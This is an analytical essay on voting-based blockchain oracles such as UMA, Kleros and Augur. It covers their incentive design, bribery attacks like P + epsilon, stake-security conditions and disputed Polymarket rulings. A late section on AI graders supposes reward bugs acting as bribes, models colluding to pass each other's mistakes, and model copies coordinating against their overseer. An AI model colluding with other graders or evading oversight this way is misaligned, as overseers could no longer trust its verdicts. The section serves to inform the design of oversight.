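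An answer wins only if holders of at least 5 million tokens vote and holders of 65% of all staked tokens support it. Otherwise, the question goes to another round. If holders of 80% of the staked tokens vote, the winner needs about 81% of the votes cast. UMA says it raised the threshold to 65% to require stronger agreement and give voters time to reconsider.

Voters who choose a losing answer or miss the vote lose 0.1% of their stake, and the winning voters share the proceeds. With 10,000 tokens staked, a losing voter loses 10, and a winning voter gains 2.5 if 80% of the staked tokens back the winning answer. Stakers also earn about 17% a year just for staking. UMA's *DVM 2.0* explains that the designers set the penalty to cancel out these earnings for someone who misses every vote or gets them all wrong. In an audit, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2022) noted that an earlier version of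 UMA gave people a reason to create needless votes because it paid a fixed reward for each one.

### Kleros and Augur

Kleros is more like a court. Its contract draws a few jurors at random from people who have staked its token, PNK, and larger stakes give a better chance of selection. A small jury saves everyone else the effort of studying the case. Kleros has specialized courts for different types of dispute and bases their fees mainly on the work required of jurors. The parties submit evidence, and jurors vote without seeing each other's votes. Kleros also encourages jurors to explain their decisions.

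Anyone who suspects a bad ruling can pay for an appeal to a larger random jury. The fees grow exponentially with each appeal, which limits how long someone can delay a case. Jurors earn fees if they voted for the answer that wins the final round, even if their own jury decided otherwise. If they voted for a different answer, they can lose some of their PNK. Kleros argues that this makes jurors think about how a wider group would vote. Jurors also have a reason to write good explanations, because later juries can read them.

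This works only if appeals are likely enough. Suppose a juror is sure that "yes" is right but expects the rest of the jury to say "no". Voting "yes" pays off only if someone appeals and the final jury says "yes". With fixed rewards and penalties, the juror does better by voting "yes" only if that outcome is more likely than not. Appeals can also make later juries less independent. *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, warns that the second group of voters may anchor on the first group's published result. It suggests having two groups vote at the same time and using a third only if they disagree.

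On Augur, another prediction market platform, reporters stake the platform's Reputation token on the outcome they say occurred. The white paper *Augur* (2015) treats their consensus as the truth. Other token holders can dispute an outcome by posting progressively larger bonds. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (Williams and Peterson, 2019) analyzes a similar scheme in which each dispute requires twice the stake behind the current answer. If the first stake is worth $100, the tenth dispute costs $102,400. Growing bonds make small errors cheap to correct and draw attention to questions that few people were watching, which makes it harder to get a false answer accepted. As a last resort, the token splits into rival versions, one for each answer, and holders must choose between them. The hope is that only the truthful version will keep its value.

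### Voters who can talk

Schelling's players couldn't talk to each other. Williams and Peterson, who co-wrote Augur's white paper, point out that blockchain voters can discuss a vote in advance and sign binding contracts about it. A coalition large enough to form the majority can agree on a false answer and collect the reward.

Secret voting prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent coordination or bribery, as UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) claims it does. Voters can still tell each other how they plan to vote, and someone offering a bribe can wait until the votes are public and then pay. UMA also provides a public channel for discussing disputes. Its *Voter Guide* warns that some commenters may be trying to influence the vote for profit and tells voters to check claims independently.

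Defenders reply that communication between voters usually favors the truth. Anyone can point to a public record, while a liar has to persuade voters that most others will back the same lie. Buterin considered an attacker who controls 1% of the votes, announces a false answer and promises a tiny reward for supporting it. In theory everyone should switch to the false answer, but in 2014 Buterin called this absurd in practice because coordinating a move away from the truth is so hard. Buterin did expect a coalition with 49% of the votes to succeed.

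Williams and Peterson develop another defense based on repeated play. In their simplest design, the people who need answers pay fees to a pool of token holders. Before the next question, the fee payers remove the tokens of anyone who lied or failed to answer, so those tokens earn no more fees. Lying then costs voters money even if they are in the majority. Williams and Peterson prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the value voters would lose exceeds everything they could gain from the lie, including on outside bets. Under some further conditions, the result holds even when voters can form coalitions.

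Honesty is not the only equilibrium, however. Within a single round, the people paying for answers gain nothing by punishing liars instead of honest voters, so the scheme relies on their concern for later rounds. They must also be able to recognize a lie, so the proof covers only answers that are common knowledge, which Williams and Peterson informally describe as facts that anyone with internet access can quickly verify. If the answer is not common knowledge, the correct response in their scheme is "invalid". This defense doesn't help an overseer who can't tell which graders lied.

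### Guessing and judging

The legal scholars Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel object that voters in Kleros and UMA guess how others will vote instead of judging the case. UMA says its penalties give voters an incentive to side with the majority. The two scholars conclude that the resulting decisions should not count as arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce. They argue that arbitrators must look for the best-justified answer and weigh each other's arguments, so even a correct guess does not count as a judgement.

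For settling ground truth, the result matters more than each voter's reasoning. Two of their arguments suggest that the result could be wrong. First, people seldom go to court over something obvious, so a case that reaches a vote probably has no focal point. Second, a focal point can be false, because voters who believe that most of the others share a prejudice or misconception earn more by voting for it.

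Evidence from Polymarket weakens the first argument. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they examined arose because someone proposed an answer before the specified time. Many disputes are therefore routine corrections, which UMA pays people to make. But the argument may still apply to the many other disputes.

Kleros's answer to the second argument is that evidence and written reasons can correct a shared mistake. This is plausible when the evidence is easy to check. For example, a link to the state's website would correct the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. But several juries might fail to correct a subtle error in a physics calculation, especially if each juror expects the others to miss it.

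Liu and colleagues add that when a vote is final, the winning answer becomes correct by definition, so nothing in the system can show that the voters were wrong. They propose letting anyone who posts a bond take the result to a trusted reviewer, which brings back the need for a trusted judge.

### A clear question and an ambiguous one

UMA gives the example question "Did the Eagles win the Super Bowl?" After the game, every voter can check the result in seconds and knows that the others can too. Someone who wants a false verdict has to convince voters that most of the others will deny a result they can all see. Discussion only makes the result more widely known, and any appeal would go to people who can also look it up. A voter who guesses what the others will say will therefore give the right answer. Under UMA's rules, if someone correctly proposes the winner five minutes before the game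 ends, voters should choose "too early", because the Eagles had not yet won.

In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket question about a peace deal with Iran was in dispute because the rules required "permanent" peace and the agreement was interim (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). If 60% of voters privately thought an interim deal did not count, but the betting odds strongly favored "yes" and voters expected each other to follow the odds, they would all vote "yes". The verdict would then not reflect how most of them read the rules. UMA's guide for voters describes the odds as helpful to review, yet the odds themselves partly reflect traders' guesses about the vote. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a different dispute in which a vote failed to reach the threshold. Several users then called for "yes" because of the market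 price and the lead "yes" already had.

The defenses that work for the Super Bowl do little here. Both sides can quote the rules, and an appeal brings in more people with the same doubts. Later events may never show who was right, so repeated play can't punish anyone for lying. More precise wording would help. For price reports, Buterin suggested naming the exchange and the exact minute, but noted that this gives more power to whoever writes the definition. Polymarket can publish clarifications after betting begins, though it says they can't change the question's fundamental intent. A clarification may give voters a focal point, but the company that runs the market supplies it.

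A question can also have a definite answer that few people can check, like the black-hole calculation that took a physicist about a day. UMA's penalties depend on the size of a voter's stake, not the difficulty of the question. A gain of 2.5 tokens is unlikely to pay for a day of physics, so voters would do better to back an answer from a well-known laboratory and expect others to do the same. Liu and colleagues propose rewards that account for the effort of checking, and Kleros already sets fees by the work involved. Higher pay could persuade qualified jurors to do the calculation, but jurors who can't follow it would still earn the most by guessing which answer the others will trust.

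## What does it cost to buy a verdict?

To buy a verdict outright, a briber has to outbid the reward for voting with the majority. Suppose 100 voters each earn a dollar for siding with the majority, the true answer is "no", and everyone expects "no" to win. A briber who wants "yes" to win must offer 51 voters more than the dollar each would give up. At $1.10 each, the bribes would cost $56.10.

In January 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Miller thought of a way to get the same verdict for nothing, which Buterin set out in *The P + epsilon Attack*. The briber promises P + ε, the usual reward plus a small extra, to everyone who votes "yes", but pays only if "no" wins. With a reward of $1 and an extra of 10 cents, each voter faces these payoffs:

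| | Vote "no" (true) | Vote "yes" (false) before the offer | Vote "yes" (false) after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "no" | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Most others vote "yes" | $0 | $1 | $1 |

A voter who thinks "no" will win with probability q expects to earn q dollars by voting "no". After the offer, voting "yes" earns 1.10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 0.10q dollars, which is always more than q. Even a voter who is certain that the attack will fail earns more by joining it. So all 100 vote "yes", "yes" wins, and the briber owes nothing. A liar normally has to convince voters that most of the others will lie too, but a briber who takes on the risk of failure does not.

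The briber does need capital, because if the attack falls just short, 49 voters can claim $1.10 each, or $53.90 in total. Voters must believe they will be paid, so the briber might lock the money in a blockchain contract, use a trusted escrow service or stake a reputation on the promise. Voters must also be able to prove how they voted, which is easy on a public blockchain because the briber's contract can read both the votes and the result.

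The table leaves out the case in which a single vote decides the outcome. DanielVarga (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, describes a version with 99 players, a reward of 10 points and a bribe of 11, in which every player loses a point if the attack succeeds. A commenter pointed out that if 50 players vote honestly and 49 take the bribe, nobody gains by switching. An honest player who switched would make the attack succeed and get 9 points instead of 10. With the vote split 50 to 49, the attacker would owe 539 points in bribes. Buterin replied that such a fine balance couldn't last among many real and fallible players, and that designers should assume a single voter has no chance of deciding the result.

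The survey *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) classifies the attack as theoretical, but something similar has happened outside blockchains. A commenter on *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, cites the takeover fight between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal, in which one side made shareholders an offer of this kind and the other responded with its own.

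### Deposits, later rounds and split votes

Sztorc's remedy is to require a large deposit from each voter and to take more of it from the minority the closer the vote is. In a nearly even vote, the minority loses its whole deposit. If each of the 100 voters has deposited $100, the briber must promise each voter $101.10 instead of $1.10, and must have about $4,950 available instead of $53.90. This rules out poor attackers, but a rich one still pays nothing if the attack works. Deposits can also help the attacker, because honest voters who expect "yes" to win also expect to be in the minority and lose their $100.

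UMA's penalties are much smaller than this. In the previous section's example of a voter with 10,000 tokens staked, a promise of 13 tokens would more than make up for being in the minority.

UMA's *Known Issues*, which describes an early version of the system, considers a simpler bribe, which the attacker pays regardless of the result. The honest voters share a fixed pot of new tokens, so if half of the voters take the bribe, the other half get twice the usual reward, and a bribe of just over that amount is enough. UMA proposes that token holders respond to any bribe by voting to raise the reward. That could work against a public offer that stays open for a while, but token holders can't outbid a bribe they don't know about. Raising the reward also dilutes the value of existing tokens.

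Another defense is to let the next round of voting decide who gets paid for this one. Voters in round 2 would reward only those who told the truth in round 1, voters in round 3 would do the same for round 2, and so on. This is meant to force an attacker to corrupt every future round too. Buterin sees two flaws. First, an attacker could pay to corrupt just one round in the distant future. Voters would expect that round to reward the attacker's helpers, which would give them a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the present. Second, people value future income less than present income. At 5% interest, rewards of $1 a year forever are worth only $20 today, so a bribe somewhat above $20 would outweigh them. Requiring a large deposit from voters gives the same protection more simply.

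Voters could also try to take the briber's money. If 51 vote "no" and 49 vote "yes", the true answer wins and the briber has to pay. The group earns 51 × $1 + 49 × $1.10, or $104.90, compared with $100 if they all vote the same way. But everyone would rather be among the 49, and if enough of the 51 switch, "yes" wins and the briber pays nothing. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If each voter votes "yes" with probability 49%, "yes" wins about 38% of the time. Lowering the probability to 40% cuts that to about 2%, but each voter still earns more by always voting "yes".

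### Rival bribes and secret ballots

In a bet, one side's gain from a false verdict is the other side's loss, so the other side has a reason to offer bribes of its own. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that in the resulting auction the winner pays nothing, while the loser may have to pay almost half of the voters. Bribing voters is therefore a large risk for an attacker who doesn't know how rich the other side is.

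When both sides offer bribes, though, the side that offers more is more likely to win, even if it is wrong. If one side were sure to win, each voter would do better to join the losing side and collect its bribe. Voters are indifferent only when each side's chance of winning is proportional to the extra it offers on top of the usual reward. A side offering 30 cents extra against the other's 10 would win about three times in four. The honest side has some advantage, since some voters will tell the truth regardless and others will never hear of the bribes. But there may be nobody to pay for its counteroffer. Buterin notes that an attack on many people at once leaves no single victim with a strong reason to resist. The same would be true of a wrong grade that slightly harms every user of an AI system.

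Appeals give voters another way to resist an attacker. The same commenter, who co-wrote a paper on the subject, says that if the winning voters share a fixed total, it can be profitable to force an appeal in the hope that the attacker runs out of money. The attacker would then be unable to cover the next round's bribes and would have to pay this round's.

Secret ballots make bribery harder because voters can't prove how they voted. In a polling booth, they can take the money and vote as they like. UMA's ballots don't offer this protection because they are secret only until voters reveal them. Permanent secrecy is hard to combine with paying voters according to their choices. If "no" wins and a voter loses part of a deposit, the penalty proves that the voter said "yes", so the system would have to hide individual payments as well as votes. Even then, a voter could hand over the password and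 let the briber cast the vote.

### Why many small voters can be cheap

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows why a verdict can cost less to buy when many people share the votes. Suppose a false verdict would make a voting token worthless, and all the tokens together are worth $100 million. Someone who owns 51% of them would lose $51 million, so they would need a bribe of at least that much. Now suppose 51 people own 1% each. Each would lose $1 million if the attack succeeded, but each may think there is only a 2% chance that their own vote will decide the result. Taking the bribe then costs each of them an expected $20,000, so about $1 million buys all 51 votes. If they believe the attack will succeed anyway, they will sell for almost nothing.

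Newman studies Bitcoin, where computers known as miners compete to add blocks of entries to the ledger and earn a reward for each block. Newman considers an attack that rewrites about a day of the ledger with the help of miners who together hold 60% of the computing power, but no more than 5% each. The expected cost is below 1,942 block rewards, or about $310 million at the time. Compensating miners in full for the collapse of the currency would cost about 160,000 block rewards. However, if the cheaper attack stalled, it could cost more than twice the full compensation.

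Ethereum removes most of this discount through slashing, which means confiscating the deposits of participants who misbehave. A participant who endorses two conflicting versions of the ledger leaves proof in the ledger and can lose the whole deposit, so the bribe has to cover all of it. A false report about the outside world leaves no such proof. If the majority defines the truth and the false answer wins, the system penalizes the honest voters.

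Slashing has limits even on Ethereum-like systems. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) studies bribes that participants receive for misbehaving, whether or not the attack succeeds. It proves that slashing can make honesty an equilibrium again, but that everyone taking the bribe remains an equilibrium too. The more the attack lowers the token's price, the less the confiscated deposits are worth, and the less the attacker has to pay to maintain the bribery equilibrium.

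More participants do help if any one of them can stop the attack. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) analyzes a system in which a single alert is enough, so an attacker must silence every watcher. The gain needed to make this worthwhile grows in proportion to n(n − 1), where n is the number of watchers. Going from 10 watchers to 100 multiplies the required gain by 110. For a disputed answer, however, someone would have to decide whether the alert was justified.

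### When does an attack pay?

The condition for economic security is that the people who control a false verdict must lose more stake than they gain from it. Liu and colleagues state it formally. If controlling the vote takes a share α of the stake, and a false verdict is worth at most π to the attacker, then the total stake W must satisfy

αW ≥ π.

At UMA's 65% threshold, a possible gain of $1 million requires about $1.54 million in stake. UMA's early documentation assumed a 51% threshold and required participating tokens to be worth more than twice the possible profit.

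These formulas protect a vote only if the attackers lose their stake. The proposal *ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets* estimated that taking over its system would require $52 million in stake for a gain of $5 million. A reader replied that the $52 million is not a cost, because a successful attacker gets it back. The attacker would also receive the 15% penalty taken from honest voters, worth another $17 million. The proposal's author accepted this and suggested sending penalties to a common treasury. UMA has the same weakness, because a majority that votes falsely keeps its stake and shares the penalties that honest voters pay.

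The remaining deterrent is the threat that the tokens will lose their value. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that token owners have a strong incentive to do a good job because a manipulated system would make the token worthless. This is more convincing for large holders than for small ones, for the reason Newman gives. It also requires that the public notice the manipulation and care about it. Otherwise, the price of the tokens is a barrier to entry but not a penalty. This was the case in the March 2025 vote on a Ukraine minerals deal, where Cryptonewz (2025) estimated that one voter's tokens would have cost over $2 million to buy, although the market's largest winner made only about $55,000.

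An attacker's gain is harder to measure than the stake. News reports usually give a market's trading volume, but an attacker can only take money that still depends on the verdict, which traders call open interest. If two people bet $50 each, the open interest is $100. If their positions then change hands ten times at the same prices, the volume grows to many times $100, but the verdict still decides who gets the same $100. A market can also have little trading while a lot of money depends on its verdict.

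Liu and colleagues describe how an outsider could collect that money. Once the true answer is clear, positions on the false answer become almost worthless. The outsider could buy 100,000 of them at 2 cents each, for $2,000, and then corrupt the vote so that each pays a dollar. The $98,000 gain would come from the people who held positions on the correct answer.

For example, a 2025 Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports a trading volume of $242 million, at a time when all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. Trading volume is the wrong measure of gain, though, and the value of all tokens is the wrong measure of stake because most tokens didn't vote. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* reports about 18 million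 UMA tokens in the dispute. At about a dollar per token, 65% of them would be worth $11.7 million. The condition therefore failed if more than $11.7 million, about 5% of the reported volume, still depended on the verdict.

That is quite possible. Dune, a blockchain data company, reports that three large prediction markets had a combined volume of $18.7 billion in February 2026, when open interest across the sector had just passed $1 billion. That open interest is also about 5% of the volume, although a month's trading across several platforms is only a rough guide to a single question.

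Three addresses held over 70% of the votes in the suit dispute, enough to pass UMA's threshold on their own. A briber would have needed to deal with very few people, but each of them would have borne a large share of the loss if the token's price fell. The Defiant notes that there was no proof of manipulation, and reasonable people disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit.

Most disputes involve much less money. Liu and colleagues compared the open interest in 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets with the amount UMA's voters had staked at the time. In 24 of the markets, the possible gain was larger than the stake needed to control the vote, even if every staker took part. In the rest, buying the vote would be unprofitable if enough stakers took part and a majority that voted falsely lost its stake, but UMA doesn't take that stake away.

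UMA has confused open interest with cumulative volume. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) says the 2024 US presidential election market had $3.6 billion in open interest, while Stocktwits' *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* reports the same figure as cumulative volume. If $3.6 billion had depended on the verdict, UMA's 200% rule would have called for $7.2 billion in participating tokens, about 76 times what all UMA tokens were worth in July 2025. The market settled without a dispute, so it never tested the voters.

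A voting system may be unable to detect some of what a buyer gains from a verdict. UMA's early documentation warns of "parasitic" contracts that rely on its verdicts without registering. If someone bet on a vote through such a contract, the system would underestimate how much stake it needed. The same would happen if a company's sales depended on a benchmark result, because the system would have no record of those sales.

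### Splitting the token

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, explains why a voting system can't solve this problem without outside information. If 80% of voters say B, it could be that B is true and 20% are lying, or that A is true and 80% are lying. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the votes can punish the liars in both. Buterin calls a system objective if it can run on its own rules and published data, and subjective if its users need outside information to use it safely. An objective system needs no supervision, but a big enough attacker can exploit it. A subjective system can make attacks unprofitable, but only because people outside it judge what happened.

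The proposed subjective system splits into two copies when voters disagree. One treats answer A as correct and rewards everyone who voted for it, and the other does the same for B. Each copy has its own token. Users then choose which copy to ask in future, and they should prefer the one in which truthful voters have gained influence. That leaves bribed voters with tokens that nobody wants. Augur's last resort, described in the previous section, works in much the same way.

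Users can't do this for every small disagreement, so Buterin adds an alarm. Voters in the majority normally earn P, but for an hour after the vote anyone can raise the alarm by depositing 50P, which forces a split. On each copy, voters who gave the answer that copy treats as correct earn 5P, and the others lose 10P. If the alarm was justified, the person who raised it gains 50P on the copy that users keep.

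Suppose A is true but a voter expects most of the others to vote B. Voting B would earn P if nobody objected, but voting A and raising the alarm would earn 55P. Every voter has the same incentive, so anyone who votes B should expect an alarm and a loss of 10P. If the voter expects the others to vote A, voting A is best anyway. Honest voting is therefore the only equilibrium, provided that users quickly abandon the false copy. An ordinary P + ε offer would be far too small to change this.

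Some users, including automatic contracts and household devices, can't judge for themselves. Buterin suggests that they follow the copy whose token has the higher market price. An attacker could push up the price of the false copy's token for a while, but would have to keep buying tokens that others were eager to sell.

This approach has two serious limits. A system can copy its own token but not the dollars in a bet, which can only go to one side, so Buterin says that such a system must not control valuable assets that belong to something outside it. Enough people must also be able to recognize the truth. That is reasonable to expect for Buterin's example, the temperature in San Francisco, but not for a calculation that takes a specialist a day. The people who asked for a verdict on that calculation would have to choose between the copies without knowing the answer, and the market price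 would mostly reflect the guesses of other people who didn't know it either.

### Bribes for AI graders

A verdict can be corrupt without anyone offering money. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found some UMA voters held positions in the markets they were ruling on. These voters already gain from one of the answers, so they have a reason to vote for it without any promise, proof or contract.

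This is the more useful comparison for AI graders, which aren't paid money, because reward can act as a bribe during training. If developers reward a model for agreeing with other graders, the first two columns of the payoff table above show its incentives. Anything that adds reward for a false report, such as a bug in the scoring program or a preference for confident language, then has the same effect as the briber's offer, even if nobody intends it.

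Models that grade each other could also exchange favors. If model A regularly grades model B's work and B grades A's, each can gain by passing the other's mistakes as long as the other does the same. They don't need a contract because they deal with each other repeatedly. An overseer can make this harder by assigning graders at random and hiding whose work they are grading. Secret ballots are also easier to arrange with models than with people, because the overseer controls what each model can read, remember and send.

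Secrecy protects much less against a shared interest. If several copies of one model all favor the same false answer, perhaps because it makes their own work look better, they can all report it without communicating. DanielVarga observes that players can best coordinate by reasoning alone when they know that the others respond to the same inputs in the same way, as software copies do. In principle, such copies could keep to the 51–49 split that tempts human voters to defect, and so take a briber's money while the truth still won. They could also coordinate this way against the overseer, in which case corrupting 100 copies may cost no more than corrupting one.

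Deposits don't carry over easily either. A model has no savings to confiscate. The nearest equivalent is to take away reward when it gives a false verdict, but the overseer must first find out which verdicts were false.

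## What do the dispute records of crypto oracles show?

The blockchain keeps Polymarket's proposals, objections and votes, so its history shows how these votes work in practice. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed the record up to a fixed point and counted 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals. Votes were rarer than disputes because a first objection only leads to a new proposal. After such a reset, the median wait for the next proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of the system.

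Most questions are easy to settle. Anyone can look up who won a match or an Oscar, and someone who proposed a false answer would probably lose their bond. Many disputes are easy too. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they examined concerned proposals made too early. They class these as benign errors, along with technical failures and honest misreadings of the rules.

The averages are therefore a poor measure of how well voters handle contested questions. Suppose 100,000 questions lead to 1,000 disputes, and half of those are about premature proposals. If voters got the other 500 wrong and every other question was settled correctly, the system would still be 99.5% accurate. An AI overseer would want a vote on questions like those 500, since cheaper methods could settle the rest.

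Disputes have since become more frequent. Market Briefs reports that 230 Polymarket contracts went to an UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. It puts the total for the past year at nearly 2,000 contracts, with roughly $5 billion at stake. That total exceeds Nechepurenko's whole count, which must therefore leave out most disputes from 2026. Trading also grew quickly, so it is unclear whether a larger share of questions is now disputed.

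The wording of a question can change while people are betting on it. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators and matched them with the formal requests for an answer that Polymarket sends to UMA. In 83% of the matches, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. In newer versions of the system, the median gap between request and first proposal is two to nine days, which leaves time for the rules to change after people have bet.

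### Four large disputes

A vote can go wrong in at least two ways. In vote capture, people with enough tokens impose an answer that the evidence doesn't support. With ambiguous wording, honest and careful voters can reach either answer. Critics have accused UMA's voters of capture in many disputes, including these:

| Question | Date of verdict | Trading volume | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Ukraine agree to a US minerals deal before April? | March 2025 | About $7 million | Yes |
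| Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July? | July 2025 | About $240 million | No |
| Will Strategy sell any bitcoin by May 31? | June 2026 | Over $60 million | No |
| Will the US and Iran agree to a permanent peace deal? | June 2026 | $479 million across several deadlines | Yes |

The minerals deal is the clearest failure. Ukraine and the United States were close to signing in February 2025, but the plan collapsed after their presidents argued in public, and the two countries didn't sign until April 30. Anyone arguing for "yes" in March had to treat the unsigned terms as an agreement. Liu and colleagues conclude that no qualifying agreement existed and that it was too early to settle the question. Someone proposed "yes" anyway, someone else disputed it, and the voters upheld it.

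One holder, who cast about a quarter of the votes, was accused of rigging the result. To reach a majority, "yes" also needed votes from others who together held at least as many tokens. The holder's motive is unclear, since their tokens would have cost far more than anyone won on the bet. Many voters may have chosen "yes" because they expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. We can't tell from the votes alone whether this kind of herding or capture decided the result, but either way the wording was not the main problem. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification but refused refunds, saying that this was not a market failure.

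The dispute about the suit is different. Ukraine's president had mostly worn military-style clothes since Russia's invasion, but in June 2025 he came to a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers. Those arguing for "yes" pointed out that some news outlets called this a suit. Those arguing for "no" replied that the rules required a consensus of credible reporting and that there was none. The voters chose "no".

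As the previous section noted, three addresses held enough votes to impose either answer, but there was no proof of manipulation. The wording was ambiguous, and the vote was so concentrated that capture would have been easy. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* cites an estimate that large holders own 95% of all UMA tokens, compared with just over half of Ethereum's currency. It also quotes the trader RememberAmalek, who complained about the largest holders' power and admitted to betting on UMA's rulings instead of the facts, which makes sense because the ruling decides who gets paid.

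### A sale that came to light a day late

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company known for its large bitcoin holdings. On June 1, 2026, it told the US securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), the Polymarket contract that depended on the sale had a trading volume of more than $60 million.

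Nobody denied that the sale had happened in May, but people disputed whether it counted, since the public had learned of it only after the deadline. Holders of "yes" argued that the question was about the date of the sale, not the date of the filing. One of them had bet $19,610 at about 11 cents a share and stood to receive about $200,000. Those in favor of "no" argued that nobody could have confirmed the sale before the deadline. Polymarket took this side, telling voters in a notice that no company statement, blockchain data or consensus of credible reporting had confirmed a sale in time, and that later confirmation didn't qualify. People had already challenged two proposals of "no", so the question went to a vote, and "no" won on June 3.

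The versions of the contract with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 settled as "yes" without a dispute. Officially, Strategy had sold bitcoin by June 30 but not by May 31, although it made the sale in May. This is consistent if "sells by" means "is publicly known to have sold by". That reading lets the contract close on time, without waiting for facts that may emerge later. But an evaluator who used it to grade forecasts would mark a correct forecast wrong because the evidence came out a day late.

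The Defiant quotes the analyst Eric Conner accusing large holders of using ambiguous rules to save their own bets. But this result could have happened without capture. Polymarket can't overrule a vote, but every voter could infer from its notice which answer the others were likely to choose, and voters lose tokens for being in the minority. Polymarket in effect settled the meaning of ambiguous wording that it had written itself. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that two holders of "yes" sued in New York on July 3. They allege that the added language turned a question about a sale into one about public confirmation of a sale.

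### Was the peace with Iran permanent?

The largest of the four disputes concerned a series of contracts with different deadlines. According to the rules in Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, an agreement qualified if it explicitly indicated that hostilities between the two countries "have ended or will permanently cease", or used equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements didn't count.

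On June 14, 2026, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes both a passage that declares "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and a commitment to negotiate and reach a final agreement within 60 days, so each side in the dispute could cite the text. A later contract, described in Struct's *Will the UNSC adopt a resolution endorsing the final US-Iran deal*, gives some support to "no". According to its rules, the memorandum was to culminate in a "final deal" that the UN Security Council would endorse. But the memorandum could have ended the fighting permanently and left other matters, such as Iran's nuclear program, to the final deal.

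The dispute over the contract with a June 15 deadline was also about timing. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that President Trump declared the deal complete on June 14 and that Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized the memorandum. Supporters of "yes" took this as public confirmation by both governments, while opponents said the statements were not enough. Ynetnews reports that the rules required an official signing or public announcements by both governments that they had signed, and that the official signing took place only on June 17. That day, Trump also said that the United States could go back to bombing Iran if he didn't like the memorandum.

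"Yes" won the vote. One of the losing bettors, Omer Aganihu, analyzed the vote and found that the largest of the 565 voters held 16.7% of the voting power and the top seven, who all voted "yes", held 50.3%. Ynetnews concludes that seven people effectively decided the outcome. Aganihu also linked at least three wallets that had bet on "yes" to votes for "yes".

The voting figures don't support that conclusion. The Block reports that more than 99% of the voting power had backed "yes" by the morning of June 17, while the vote was still open. The seven largest voters had enough power to decide the question, but if that share held to the end, about 98% of the remaining votes would have been for "yes" without them.

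Such strong agreement is odd for a question that divided traders. Even if nine in ten voters had independently read the memorandum as permanent, about a tenth of the smaller holders' votes should have gone to "no". People who study such rules regularly may have found the case easier than the bettors did. Or many voters with doubts may have voted for the answer they expected to win, which the payment rule encourages. The wording was clearly ambiguous and the vote was concentrated, but there is no proof of capture.

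Chepkova (2026) points out in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* that people could keep trading throughout. Volume on the June 15 contract rose from about $120 million on June 17 to a final $177 million. The deadline had already passed, so this trading was mostly a bet on the vote. By the time of the Ynetnews report, the two sides were attacking each other again. The voters could still have been right, because the question was what the agreement said, not whether it would last.

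### Voters with money on the outcome

In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), an investigation of UMA's voters. It begins with Garrick Wilhelm, who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm learned that mostly anonymous token holders would decide the dispute, and that nothing stopped them from voting on questions they had bet on.

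Chepkova summarizes the newspaper's main findings. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. Market Briefs reports more than 300 such disputes.

The finding about financial stakes is easy to misread because a dispute counts toward it even if only one voter, with a handful of tokens, had a stake in the market. If 500 people vote and each has a one in 2,000 chance of holding a position, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them does, even though the typical voter has no stake. To tell whether interested voters decide disputes, we would need to know how many tokens they held, how they voted and whether the result would have been different without them.

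On the other hand, the investigators could count only the links they could trace. A voter can hide a bet by placing it from a separate wallet or through a friend, so the true number of conflicts is probably higher. The figures on concentration are also uncertain. Nechepurenko warns against treating an address as an owner, since one person can control several wallets and one wallet can hold the tokens of several people. Ten wallets could therefore represent fewer than ten people or many more.

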